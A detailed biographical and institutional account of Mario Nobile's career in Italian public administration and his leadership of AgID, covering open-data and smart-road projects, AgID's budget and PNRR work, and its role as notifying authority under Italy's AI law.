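# Mario Nobile: career in Italian public administration and leadership of the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID)

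## Before AgID: engineer, local manager and ministry digital director, 1996 to 2023

Mario Nobile is an Italian civil engineer and public manager. Since 23 March 2023 he has been Director General of the Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), the state agency that sets rules and plans for digital public services in Italy. Before that, he worked in the public sector for almost twenty-five years, first in regional and local bodies and then at the Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (MIT), where he ran the information systems from 2015.

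Italian ministries divide their career managers into two ranks. A second-level manager usually runs a division, while the first level is the rank for heading a directorate. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti's register of managers, updated to January 2023, has 38 first-level posts and 189 second-level ones. The government can also put a second-level manager in charge of a directorate, and after five years in such posts the manager moves up to the first level, as Nobile did.

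The fullest account of his career is his own CV, which he signed in Italian in April 2023 (AgID's *Curriculum vitae di Mario Nobile*) and in English in July 2024 (AgID's *Curriculum vitae of Mario Nobile*). In both versions he declares under his own responsibility that the contents are true. This makes the CV decent evidence of which posts he held, but rather weak on how well the work turned out.

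### Bologna and Fermo, 1996 to 2010

Nobile graduated with honours in civil engineering, then a five-year degree, from the University of Bologna in 1996. The same year he attended a residential seminar on information technology and organisations at the IBM foundation in Italy, and in 1997 he took a one-year specialisation in environmental sciences at Bologna. As a freelance in Bologna in 1997 and 1998, he wrote and maintained territorial information systems, which link maps to databases and calculation models, for technicians and companies that ran utility networks. He also appraised companies' industrial research as an expert.

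He entered public service on 1 July 1998, according to the ministry's register. Until 2000 he was a technical officer in the Emilia-Romagna region's soil protection service. He examined and designed projects, worked on river-basin plans and helped the Romagna basin authority draw up spending programmes under national soil protection laws.

In 2001 he moved south to the Marche region and took his first executive job, as Director General of COSIF, the industrial development consortium of the Fermo area. Forty-three municipalities had founded it together with the province, the chamber of commerce, a local bank foundation and two employers' associations. Its task was to promote the area's industry, crafts, trade and tourism and to give firms technical help. Nobile also handled COSIF's technical assistance to an urban redevelopment programme, which won funding to design roads and a service centre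 for the district. In 2003 he gave a conference paper on how to value infrastructure that serves the logistics of the local shoe industry.

From 2007 to 2010 he was a manager in the provincial administrations of Ascoli Piceno and Fermo, responsible for planning, local public transport and information technology. He also ran the data centre and the programmes to extend broadband. The Union of Italian Provinces (UPI) made him national coordinator of its cycling group at a government forum on sustainable mobility.

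A 2004 law created the Province of Fermo from part of Ascoli Piceno. The new province needed systems to register incoming documents, manage its staff and keep its accounts, which until then had belonged to the parent province. Nobile set up a separate data centre for Fermo so that the new administration had all three services from its first day. By his own account, the handover caused no interruption.

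Between 2001 and 2011 he also taught laboratory courses in computing, computer-aided design and structural diagnostics as a contract professor at Bologna's Faculty of Architecture in Cesena. In 2011, when he was already working in Rome, he completed a PhD in transport engineering at Bologna and taught trainee managers at the state school of public administration. Since 2019 he has taught a course on managing digital transformation at Unitelma Sapienza, a university in Rome.

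The subjects of the ten publications in Nobile's CV changed along with his career. Three, from 2003 to 2005, are on fracture mechanics. They cover how to estimate stress around cracks in plates and how to predict where a crack will start in beams and pipes and in which direction it will grow. Others deal with waterways, network design software, geographic information systems in transport planning, and cycling policy. The last is a 2019 book on self-driving vehicles and smart roads that he edited with Domenico Crocco and others.

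### From housing policy to information systems

Sources disagree about when he joined the ministry. 5G Italy's conference profile, *Mario Nobile*, gives 2010, as does Motor Valley, the organisation behind a car-industry festival in Modena. His CV gives 2011. The register dates his second-level rank there from 21 April 2010, which largely resolves the disagreement in favour of 2010. The CV's date is probably the start of the first ministry post it lists.

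That post was in housing policy. He worked on urban redevelopment, property funds, subsidised housing, building cooperatives and reconstruction after earthquakes. His Italian CV lists him as a manager in the housing directorate. The English version overstates the role by putting him "in charge of" the directorate; he first headed a directorate in 2015. From 2012 to 2015 he ran the division that managed the ministry's headquarters buildings, their technical equipment and the ministry's logistics. He started construction of parking shelters with solar panels at one of the ministry's Rome sites.

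According to the register, Nobile was promoted on 22 January 2015 to head the directorate for information and statistical systems, which later added "digitalisation" to its name. 5G Italy dates his appointment as Director General to November 2015, and Motor Valley dates it to February of that year. The government renewed him in January 2018 and January 2021, each time for three years. His CV describes him as a first-level manager from 2015, which fits the job he held, but he did not personally gain that rank until 22 January 2020.

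As part of this post, he was also the ministry's transparency officer from 2015 to 2022 and the official responsible for its digital transition from 2017. From 2015 he was the ministry's contact for AgID's main product, the Three-Year Plan, a rolling plan for information technology in public administration, so he knew the plan as a user long before he became responsible for it. Three projects from this period are documented well enough to check against the CV.

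### OpenCantieri: building sites as open data

The earliest was OpenCantieri, a public website on the progress of roads, railways and other works. The ministry launched it at the Italian Digital Day in Turin, along with a new portal for open data, which anyone may download and reuse (European Data Portal, *Two new Italian Open Data initiatives launched*). Version 2.0 followed on 15 February 2016.

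The ministry placed its data on the open-data portal, and the charts and maps on OpenCantieri read them directly from there, so citizens and the ministry's own website used the same files. According to *OpenCantieri*, a forum post based on an account by the technology firm Sciamlab, an error in the data shows up on the public charts at once, which puts pressure on whoever produced the figure to correct it.

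Opencantieri's coverage grew quickly at first. In June 2016 the ministry added 555 sites in ports and airports and a glossary of technical terms, according to a press release in Ferrovie.it's *Su Opencantieri del Mit anche porti e aeroporti* (2016). Opencantieri also won a prize at Forum PA, a public-administration event with 258 entries, according to Trasporti-Italia's *Forum Pubbliche Amministrazioni*. By then it covered about 1,500 works.

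Through the Open Government Partnership, an international body, governments make transparency commitments that outsiders review. Italy's plan for 2016 to 2018 included a follow-on to OpenCantieri: two platforms on which citizens could assess and debate public works, and automatic weekly updates with data from the regions. The Partnership's *Public Works 2.0* rates this commitment "low" for ambition and "marginal" for early results. Those ratings don't cover the original site, but the commitment's description calls the existing database "only a partial overview of public works" and puts its updates at every three months, so the "live" charts showed the latest file rather than real-time data.

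Upkeep seems to have been the weak point. In September 2023 the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti (2023) uploaded a new file of indicators for major works to its open-data portal under a label still dated 31 December 2019. The contact address was still Nobile's, almost six months after he had left. The data may have been newer than the label, and other files may have been more current, but the outdated label casts some doubt on the CV's description of the portals as "international best practices". The prize and the early growth support the more modest claim that the site was well designed and gave the public data it had not had in that form.

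### Smart roads and permits for self-driving vehicles

Nobile's directorate moved from publishing data to helping regulate a technology with the Smart Road project. The ministry began consulting carmakers, insurers and other experts in June 2016. The rules then stalled because the 2017 budget law lacked the provisions they needed, and Parliament passed these only in the next budget law, according to *Decreto Smart Road e le novità in tema di sperimentazione su strada* in the Automobile Club's law review. The minister, Graziano Delrio, signed Ministerial Decree 70/2018 on 28 February 2018. Its full text is the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti's *Modalità attuative e strumenti operativi della sperimentazione su strada* (2018).

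Half of the decree covers Smart Roads, which are roads whose operators have installed systems to monitor traffic, process the data, pass information to drivers and public bodies, and communicate with newer vehicles. Operators must install these systems on new roads in the main European and national networks, on existing ones when they undergo technological or structural works, and on the rest according to a timetable. Operators pay for the systems and may ask to have the cost recognised as an investment under their concessions.

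The other half lets companies and researchers test self-driving vehicles in ordinary traffic. A manufacturer, university or research body applies to the ministry's directorate for motor vehicles and must show, among other things, that:

- the vehicle already has type approval in its version without the self-driving technology;
- the owner of each road has agreed to the tests;
- the applicant has covered at least 3,000 kilometres with self-driving vehicles in simulation or on closed tracks, and the vehicles in the application a further 3,000;
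- it has liability insurance with a ceiling at least four times the normal minimum for that vehicle.

A human supervisor must stay on board, able to take over at any moment, and is responsible for the vehicle even when the software is driving. The supervisor must have held a licence for five years, taken a special driving course and completed at least 1,000 kilometres of earlier tests. The vehicle has to record its position, speed, mode and sensor data at least ten times a second. A permit lasts one year and lists the vehicles, the drivers and the stretches of road. The ministry can suspend or revoke it if the tests endanger traffic.

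The motor-vehicle directorate, not Nobile, issued these permits. It did so after an opinion from the Smart Road Observatory, a technical committee that the head of Nobile's directorate chaired ex officio. Nobile signed the committee's internal rules, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti's *Osservatorio tecnico di supporto per le Smart Road* (2018), on 4 May 2018. The members, mostly directors from other parts of the ministry, were unpaid and decided by simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking ties. The motor-vehicle director could attend the discussion of a test application but not vote on it. The rules also created an official logo, reserved for roads that the Observatory had checked against the decree.

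VisLab, a company in Parma, submitted the first application in December 2018, asking to test on city streets there and in Turin. According to the Osservatorio tecnico smart road's *Relazione annuale 2019* (2020), the Observatory gave a favourable opinion in May 2019, the motor-vehicle directorate then granted the permit, and the Observatory later examined the company's quarterly reports. Nobile had meanwhile signed agreements on behalf of the ministry with Turin, and with Modena and its university, which were preparing their own test areas.

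The members hoped for more applications by the end of 2020, including some for motorways. The requests highlighted in the Osservatorio tecnico smart road's *Relazione annuale 2020* (2021) again came from VisLab, which asked for a renewal, extra supervisors and new stretches of road. The lull was partly due to the pandemic, which forced the Observatory to postpone a national meeting with road operators and industry. The members turned to pilot projects for public transport under social distancing.

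The decree also excluded driverless shuttles without a steering wheel or pedals, because it admitted only vehicles with type approval. The French firm Navya, the American firm Local Motors and the Padua start-up Next wanted to bring such shuttles to Italian streets. The Observatory helped to draft a replacement regulation, which it described in the first annual report as close to completion. A year later, the draft had been through the European Commission and gone to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, but the process was still not complete.

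In the legal analysis *Smart cars and smart roads*, Pellegatta (2022) called the rules "an effective first attempt" but thought lawmakers would have to reconsider many of the choices in the decree once testing ended and ordinary drivers began to use such vehicles.

Most of the visible results came later. The Politecnico di Milano obtained a permit with the Observatory's support and began tests with the motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia on roads open to traffic, according to Trasporti-Italia's *Autostrade per l'Italia, guida autonoma*. In April 2025 one of its cars, with a driver at the wheel throughout, drove three kilometres of the Naples ring road in open traffic and adjusted its speed to limits sent from a control centre, according to a ministry statement in Ferrovie.it's *Sulla Tangenziale di Napoli primo test auto a guida autonoma* (2025).

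On 4 June 2026 the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti (2026) announced that the same ring road had become Italy's first certified Smart Road. The certificate covers traffic management, digital monitoring of the road's structures and real-time communication with connected vehicles, as Jakhnagiev (2026) reported for the news agency Vista.

The first road was certified eight years after the decree, and Nobile had been gone for three of those years. His office can't fairly be blamed for the whole delay, since the decree left construction and spending to road operators. He can fairly claim credit for a working procedure, which produced its first permit about a year after the decree took effect. The ministry was still certifying roads under the same decree in 2026.

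### AINOP: a national archive of public works

The collapse of the Morandi bridge in Genoa on 14 August 2018 made it clear that nobody could see in one place what the various authorities knew about a given structure. In response, an emergency decree of 28 September 2018 created AINOP, the national digital archive of public works. In October 2019 a further decree from the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti (2019) set out how other bodies were to connect their systems to it.

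ReLUIS's *Il monitoraggio delle Opere Pubbliche* (2023), a set of ministry slides, gives the clearest account of how the system works. Regions, municipalities, motorway companies, the national road and rail operators, port authorities and anyone else who holds data on a public work must supply it. The owner first registers the work, and the system gives it a unique code made up of the type of infrastructure, its name or location, the kind of work and a few random characters that prevent duplicates. All other data are then linked to that code, including tenders, costs, drawings, inspections, maintenance, monitoring and photographs. The system has nine sections, which cover road bridges, dams, ports and public buildings, among other works, and its map view can show the earthquake and landslide risk at each structure.

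To decide which structures need money first, the ministry, through Nobile's old directorate and its technical council, signed an agreement with ENEA (the national agency for energy and new technologies) and INGV (the geophysics institute) to automatically calculate an "attention class" for bridges and similar structures. An operator sends a signed file with the structure's dimensions, condition and surroundings. The software checks the file, combines it with data on natural hazards and returns a report with a class for each type of risk and an overall class. The accuracy depends on which of three levels of detail the operator provides. By late 2023 the partners had designed the procedures and listed the data they needed.

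All of this depends on thousands of offices entering large amounts of data. In August 2019 UPI, the association of provinces that Nobile had once represented on cycling, backed the ministry's draft decree. But it warned in *Istituzione archivio informatico nazionale delle opere pubbliche* (2019) that the survey would be long and painstaking, because each body kept its information differently, and that it would need staff committed to it permanently.

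How the archive works is much easier to establish than how far it has overcome that problem. The slides come from the ministry itself and describe a design, without auditing whether the entries are complete or correct. An automatic risk class is only as reliable as the data that an operator declares. Nobile's claim to have designed, built and managed AINOP is plausible, since his directorate ran the ministry's information systems, but it provides little evidence about whether bridges are safer.

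Under the public contracts code of 2023, project documents are deposited in the archive. *Archivio informatico nazionale delle opere pubbliche* (Regione Siciliana, 2025) explains the rule to the Sicilian regional government's offices. Because officials must use the archive to carry out new works, it has better prospects than a database they fill in voluntarily for the central government, an advantage OpenCantieri never had.

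On 27 December 2022 the President of the Republic made Nobile an Officer of the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic. He moved from the ministry to AgID three months later, with ten months left in his third term.

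## Appointment in 2023 and the running of the agency

### The selection

Francesco Paorici, also an engineer, ran AgID before Nobile. His three-year term began on 20 January 2020, and the minister then in charge of innovation confirmed him in April 2021, according to AgID. When the term ended in January 2023, the government had not chosen a successor. A 1994 law lets an expired office continue for at most 45 days. During those 45 days, Paorici could handle only routine and urgent business, according to AgID's *Determinazione n. 31/2023* (2023). The period ended in early March, more than two weeks before AgID had a new head.

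Alessio Butti, the delegated undersecretary who had overseen AgID for the Prime Minister since November 2022, opened the selection on 26 January 2023. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Avviso pubblico per la selezione del Direttore Generale dell'Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale* gave candidates ten days to apply by certified email. It required a degree and proven experience in technological innovation, in running complex organisations and in administrative procedure. Candidates could come from the public or the private sector, and had to accept that the government would publish their names. Butti could interview those he thought suitable, and he expressly reserved his discretion over the final choice.

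Eighty people applied. A committee of three experts named by Butti compared the applications with the criteria in the notice and passed him four CVs, according to AgID's *Mario Nobile is the new Director General*. Butti chose Nobile and signed the decree on 23 March 2023, the day after Nobile's ministry post ended. The Court of Auditors registered the decree on 3 April as number 945, according to the preamble to a later staffing order, AgID's *Sostituzione dell'ing. Ludovico Aniballi negli incarichi di competenza*.

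The law requires a public selection but not a ranking, and the notice did not assign points to the requirements. Outsiders could therefore learn who had applied, but not why four candidates were chosen over the other 76. The process for AgID's junior recruits was more transparent. In the same week, Paorici published a list of candidates for fixed-term posts with each person's marks to two decimal places. Nobile plainly met the criteria after eight years in charge of a ministry's information systems, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was the strongest of the 80 candidates.

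Mauro Nicastri, president of the digital association Aidr, welcomed the appointment as "a high-profile choice by the government" in a statement that PRP Channel published. Nobile was an honorary member of Aidr, so the praise is weak evidence of what the wider sector thought.

### What the Director General can decide

AgID is a public body with its own legal personality and budget. Article 19 of Decree-Law 83/2012 created it. Article 21 covers its governing bodies and the appointment of its head. Article 22 abolished DigitPA and another older body, and dealt with the transfer of their staff and resources. Article 14-bis of the Digital Administration Code, the main Italian law on digital public services, defines AgID's tasks.

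*Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale* (2014), which the government published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, sets out the detailed rules. The Director General serves a renewable three-year term and may not hold another job. A steering committee of ministry and local-government representatives sets the agency's strategic direction, and the Director General attends its meetings but has no vote. A board of auditors checks the accounts, and the Court of Auditors reviews how the agency is run.

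| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Daily management, spending and work programmes | Director General |
| Cooperation with other public bodies, staff ethics code, choice of a deputy | Director General |
| Three-year agreement on targets and funding | Director General proposes, undersecretary approves |
| Budget, annual accounts and internal regulations | Director General prepares, undersecretary approves |
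| Changes to the statute | Director General proposes, government decides by decree |
| Three-Year Plan | AgID prepares, Prime Minister or delegated minister approves |

Under the statute, the Director General also assigns AgID's managers to their posts, within the tight limits of general law. Butti appointed the heads of the agency's two directorates, Antonio Maria Tambato and Chiara Giacomantonio, by decrees of October 2024, and early in 2025 the directorates assigned managers to the areas below them. Nobile was left with assignments like those in his staffing order of spring 2025. After a manager left on secondment, Nobile divided that manager's six extra roles among five colleagues. The roles ranged from a seat on a committee for strategic tenders to chief responsibility for a network contract.

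AgID needs outside approval for its organisational rules and its budget, which takes time. The government approved a change to the rules in November 2023, Nobile issued the new structure in April 2024, and it came into operation on 1 March 2025. Nobile adopted the 2024 budget in February 2024, and Butti approved it in March. At the start of 2025, Nobile had to authorise provisional spending until the end of April, limited each month to one twelfth of the previous budget, except for compulsory costs that AgID could not split up.

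The agreement with the undersecretary is the main means of political control. By 31 January each year, the Director General must propose a three-year text setting out AgID's objectives, expected results, funding and how performance will be verified. The two sides have 90 days to conclude it. The Director General reports to the undersecretary on progress every six months.

For the 2025–2027 agreement, Butti first issued a directive on 19 March 2025 and then signed the text in April. Its targets for 2026 appear in AgID's *Bilancio di Previsione anno 2026 e triennio 2026–2028*, the agency's budget. Apart from those on AI, which had by then become a priority, AgID was to:

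- settle the accreditation rules for at least one digital wallet scheme that complies with EU law;
- add two procedures to the Single Digital Gateway, the EU's common entry point to public services;
- set up a forum with private companies on the use of the wallet;
- build a secure environment in which public bodies can process protected data.

AgID can meet most of these targets on its own. Meeting them would show that Nobile had carried out his instructions, but not that anyone used the wallet or the data environment. The person who judges the results also chose Nobile, approves his budget and picks his two most senior colleagues. Nobile's legal autonomy gives him real control over daily management but little over the agency's direction.

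### AgID and its neighbours

The Department for Digital Transformation belongs to the Prime Minister's office and works directly for the undersecretary. Broadly, the department handles digital policy and much of the PNRR money for it, while AgID writes technical rules, checks whether public bodies follow them and carries out the projects the government assigns to it. AgID also gives opinions on whether central government's IT contracts are technically sound and fairly priced, supervises companies that provide services such as electronic signatures, and can fine those who break the rules on digital transition.

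The responsibilities of AgID and the department overlap in places. They are working out the new national model for electronic identification together, and they cooperate on payments to the companies that issue digital identities. Shortly before Nobile arrived, on 19 January 2023, ACN, the cybersecurity agency, began to manage the approval of cloud services for public bodies, according to the Dipartimento per la Trasformazione Digitale's *PA digitale 2026* (2023). Nobile therefore took over an agency with one fewer technical task than it had for most of Paorici's term.

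### The Three-Year Plan

Nobile was now responsible for the Three-Year Plan, which he had followed from the ministry. According to AgID, its staff draft the plan, run working groups with other public bodies, track administrations' IT spending and help administrations meet the plan's objectives through their digital-transition officers.

The edition for 2024 to 2026 has a partly new structure and covers some subjects in more depth. Docs Italia's *Piano triennale 2024-26* describes digital transformation as a reform of how an office works, both internally and with others, and not merely a purchase of technology. AgID then updated the plan every year. The updates come with "tools", worked examples and templates that an office can copy. AgID's *Aggiornamento 2025 del Piano triennale per l'informatica nella Pubblica Amministrazione 2024-2026* has 16 of them, and AgID's *Aggiornamento 2026 del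 Piano triennale per l'informatica nella Pubblica Amministrazione 2024-2026* has 22.

Some of the tools describe other institutions' work. Several of the 2025 tools come from INAIL, the public insurer for accidents at work, including an online service desk and a strategy for managing data. AgID selected these and shared them with offices that might otherwise have started from nothing. That is useful, particularly to a small municipality, but the number of tools published doesn't show how many offices adopted them.

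AgID's budget for putting the plan into practice falls from about €524,000 in 2027 to €100,000 in 2028, and its budget for direct support to administrations falls from €216,000 to €137,000. The plan needs follow-up because thousands of separate bodies have to carry it out, and these sums are small for that.

### The PNRR projects

The PNRR gave AgID far more money than usual and a fixed deadline. The agency is the implementing body for the Italian part of the Single Digital Gateway, a programme on accessible public websites, and INAD, a national index of digital addresses. It also supports the Department for Public Administration on the one-stop shops where businesses and builders apply for permits, and the culture ministry's Digital Library institute on a system to certify digital versions of cultural works.

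AgID had begun recruiting for this work under Paorici, with a competition for 67 fixed-term officials for its PNRR projects. All 14 candidates on the final list for IT specialists, which Paorici corrected on 27 January 2023, won posts. Nobile therefore inherited new specialists but no reserve list for replacing any who left.

The agency's budget, drawn up in early autumn 2025, shows each project's financial progress. The first column of figures in the table gives the PNRR funding that AgID entered in its accounts for 2026. The second gives the part for work it expected to have done before 2026, and the third gives the difference.

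| Project | Funding entered for 2026 (€ million) | Work from earlier years | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility of public websites | 18.00 | 18.00 | 0 |
| Single Digital Gateway | 14.57 | 8.00 | 6.57 |
| One-stop shops for permits | 7.59 | 5.00 | 2.59 |
| Certification of cultural works | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Data exchange for the index of public bodies | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| INAD | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |

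The total for 2026 is €42.6 million, compared with €25.9 million in the 2025 budget, but about three quarters of it relates to earlier work. The amount left for 2026 is just under €10 million, which suggests that AgID expected to have done most of the work before the final year. The main exception was the gateway, for which AgID still had to buy €6.4 million of IT services.

These forecasts are about money, however, and a project can spend its whole budget on time and still give citizens a poor service. AgID set money aside in case problems arose when it accounted for the projects, and it described doing so as a duty until the whole process was finished.

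### Digital identity and accessibility

Italians log in to most online public services with SPID, which accredited companies issue, or with the chip in the national identity card (CIE). AgID accredits and supervises the SPID companies and writes technical rules. The companies sign people up, the Interior Ministry is responsible for the card, and other public bodies have to accept both.

In January 2023, two months before Nobile's appointment, the Dipartimento per la Trasformazione Digitale announced that Italy had reached a record 33.5 million digital identities at the end of 2022. New technical rules for logging in with SPID and CIE came out the same month. Nobile can't take credit for either, and any later user growth reflects the work of the companies and demand for online services at least as much as anything AgID did.

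INAD is more clearly AgID's own work. It lists the certified email addresses at which individuals, professionals and private bodies outside the official business registers agree to receive legally valid communications. A tax office or municipality can look up the address and send a notice there instead of by registered post. AgID reports that the PNRR project linked the index to the national population register for individuals' addresses. The savings in postage and time depend on how many people choose to register an address.

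The next step is the IT-Wallet, an app for identity and official documents under the EU's revised regulation on electronic identification. AgID aims to draw up rules and run a forum with companies in 2026, and in 2027 to coordinate the public bodies that will accept the wallet. The agency has set aside €1 million a year for digital identity in 2027 and 2028.

Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use a website or app, for instance with software that reads the page aloud. AgID can train, advise and monitor, but the body that owns a website has to repair it. The accessibility programme was the largest of AgID's PNRR projects in the 2026 accounts. The €18 million shows the scale of the effort, but the results should be judged by how many barriers disappeared from public websites. Once the PNRR money ends, AgID plans to spend about €1.4 million a year on accessibility, which may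 be enough to continue monitoring and guidance but not to run a programme of the earlier size.

### After the PNRR

AgID expects its total income to fall from €60.9 million in 2026 to €39.8 million in 2027 and €37.7 million in 2028. In its budget, the agency warned that the ordinary state contribution covered only compulsory running costs and was no longer adequate for the duties that Parliament and the government had added. AgID had protected projects already under way and given up new ones. It asked for a larger contribution or other sources of funding, and pointed out that the agreement with Butti also makes the agency's objectives depend on more resources.

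The figures support AgID's bleak account of its resources, although an agency asking for money has an interest in giving one. The Economy Ministry's contribution rose by only 2.3% between the 2025 and 2026 budgets, to €18.3 million, and AgID expects the same amount in each of the next two years. Its running costs for 2027 are €18.4 million. Fines and other income from supervision bring in an estimated €775,000 a year, and accounting rules prevent AgID from using its free reserves to fill the gap in ordinary funding. The hiring plan for 2027 provides for two new employees, and the agency intends to keep relying on 40 people on loan from other administrations.

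## Artificial intelligence becomes part of the job, 2024 to 2026

AgID's first AI task under Nobile was to write guidelines on how public bodies should adopt, buy and develop AI systems. The Three-Year Plan for 2024 to 2026, approved by a Prime Minister's decree on 12 January 2024, required these guidelines. By the end of 2026 the agency also had a role in the national AI strategy and the power to regulate the laboratories that certify AI products.

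### The national strategy

A committee of experts, not AgID, wrote the Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026. The government set up the committee for this purpose on 13 October 2023 and published its text in July 2024, according to the preamble of a decree by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2026). The strategy covers research, public administration, business and training. AgID's role was in public administration, where the committee wanted guidelines to help offices adopt and buy AI. The Three-Year Plan had already given AgID that job, so the strategy mostly confirmed the agency's existing role.

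Law 132/2025, the national law on AI, gave AgID more influence over later editions of the strategy. Under article 19, the Department for Digital Transformation drafts the strategy and updates it at least every two years "in agreement with" the two national AI authorities, AgID and ACN. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on AgID's website, describes the agency's role as "support". This understates the role, because the Italian for "in agreement with" (*d'intesa*) normally means that the department needs the agencies' consent. The difference may be small in practice, because Butti oversees both the department and AgID.

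A new edition was due in 2026, but the decree of 6 May 2026 still cited the 2024–2026 document, along with the article 19 procedure. This suggests that the document had not yet been replaced. It is unclear whether the government approved a new edition later that year.

### Article 20 and the two authorities

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. For some of them, a state-approved outside organisation, called a "notified body", must check this and issue a certificate. Each member state needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors these bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects the AI systems.

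Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy did so a few weeks late, in a law dated 23 September (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

Article 20 makes AgID responsible for promoting innovation and development in AI. It also makes AgID the notifying authority, which sets and applies the procedures for assessing, accrediting and monitoring certifiers. ACN supervises AI systems, including through inspections and penalties, and promotes AI where cybersecurity is concerned. The two agencies jointly run the "sandbox", a controlled environment where companies can test AI systems under the authorities' supervision. A coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office brings together the heads of the two agencies and of the Department for Digital Transformation, so Nobile sits on it as long as he runs AgID.

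The government filled in the details by legislative decree. Its June 2026 draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, divides the work as follows.

| Matter | Authority |
|---|---|
| Approval, monitoring and fining of certifiers | AgID |
| Inspections, complaints and fines for most AI systems | ACN |
| High-risk AI in banking, investment services and insurance | Bank of Italy, Consob and IVASS, the financial regulators |
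| Biometrics for policing and borders, and certain other uses in policing, migration and justice | Garante, the data protection authority |
| Sandbox | AgID and ACN |
| Single point of contact for the EU | ACN |

The final decree keeps this division and sets out the powers of AgID and ACN in the same articles as the draft, according to *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* on the legal website Studio Cataldi. Details such as the size of fines may have changed.

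AgID's regulatory role is therefore narrower than the title "national AI authority" suggests. It can suspend a laboratory that certifies carelessly, but it can't inspect a company's chatbot or take a dangerous product off the market.

### An example: face recognition

An Italian laboratory that wants to certify systems that identify people from camera images applies to AgID and states which types of system it wants to assess. Under the AI Act, the laboratory must be independent of the companies whose products it checks and have competent staff, liability insurance and adequate security. It can use a certificate from Accredia, the national accreditation body, as evidence that it meets these requirements. Under the draft decree, AgID can use Accredia for both the assessment of the laboratory and later monitoring.

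If AgID is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The laboratory can start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it relied on evidence other than an accreditation certificate.

AgID then has to monitor the laboratory continuously, with regular and special audits at the laboratory's expense. If it finds shortcomings, it must hear the laboratory's side before it restricts, suspends or withdraws the approval. For breaches of a certifier's duties, the draft sets a maximum fine of €3 million or 1.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act would have allowed €15 million or 3%. For minor breaches, AgID can instead order the laboratory to correct the breach or publish a statement naming the laboratory and the violation.

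If a private company installs one of the certified systems and a visitor believes that it breaks the AI Act, the visitor can complain to ACN. ACN can open a case unless the complaint is clearly unfounded. It can also open one after a serious incident or a report from another authority, or on its own initiative. It can inspect the system, order corrections and impose fines. Fines for practices that the AI Act bans can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. If the investigation casts doubt on the certificate, the matter returns to AgID. The draft requires the authorities to sign agreements on sharing information and responding quickly to serious incidents.

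If the police use the system, complaints go to the Garante instead, and the laboratory could not have certified it, because the AI Act reserves that assessment for the market surveillance authority when the user is a police or immigration body. Live identification by the police also requires a court's authorisation under a separate decree, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) explains.

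AgID may not receive many applications. Of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment, education and access to public benefits, only biometrics can require an outside certifier. Even for biometrics, a manufacturer that fully applies harmonised European standards can check its own system. Other work will come from products such as machinery and medical devices, which already need outside certification under their own EU rules.

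### The decrees and the European delay

The Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two implementing decrees on 10 June 2026. Its press release, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026), begins its description of the first decree with training. Federica Meta (2026), in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, emphasized the central role of AgID and ACN. Garante Privacy (2026) gave an opinion on the draft on 29 July, while Parliament was examining it.

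Both decrees are now law. Legislative Decree 160/2026, on liability and police use of biometrics, took effect on 30 September. Legislative Decree 179/2026, which contains AgID's powers, dates from 7 October, three days before Parliament's twelve-month deadline. It took effect on 23 October, as Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) reported.

AgID still has rules to write before it can use all its powers. Under the draft, it needs its own regulation on how it imposes fines. Nobile and the head of ACN must also jointly issue decrees on who can enter the sandbox and how it works. Small companies and start-ups have priority in the sandbox, and a working group with equal numbers from each agency selects the projects and monitors the tests. These decrees give the Director General his most direct role in AI regulation under the draft.

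The EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2027, while transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content applied from 2 August 2026, according to Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*. AgID still has its duties as a notifying authority, because the AI Act's chapter on those authorities has applied since August 2025. But manufacturers have less immediate need for certificates, so fewer laboratories have a reason to apply soon. AgID gains time to prepare, but it must approve certifiers early enough for manufacturers to use them before the new deadline.

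ACN gets less relief, because the transparency rules already need enforcing.

### Staff and money

Law 132/2025 gave AgID no new money for any of this. Its final article requires public bodies to carry out the law with the staff and funds they already have. The only exception is a small foreign ministry project.

The draft decree gives AgID two sources of income. Certifiers pay for the agency's checks on them, and AgID's fines go to the Treasury, which must return the full amount to the agency, primarily for its work under the decree. Neither source will bring in much until there are certifiers to check. Fines are also a poor basis for a budget, since they would bring in nothing if certifiers followed the rules.

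Help with staff is also indirect. Members of the sandbox working group are unpaid, and universities and research institutes can lend researchers to the two agencies for the tests. It is unclear whether the decree's final financial provisions added permanent posts at AgID, whose ordinary budget was already stretched. The lack of dedicated funding in the law is a weakness because judging whether a laboratory can test a face-recognition system requires specialists whom private companies also want to hire.

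### The guidelines for public bodies

The guidelines affect far more offices than the certification work. AgID began with guidelines on adoption, and in February 2025 it opened a consultation on a first draft, *Linee Guida per l'adozione, l'acquisto, lo sviluppo di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The draft explains how an office should choose a use for AI, assess risks, manage data quality and protection, handle security and train staff. AgID also prepared a model code of ethics. Under the draft decree, regional school offices can set up committees to help schools adapt the code and the guidelines to their own rules.

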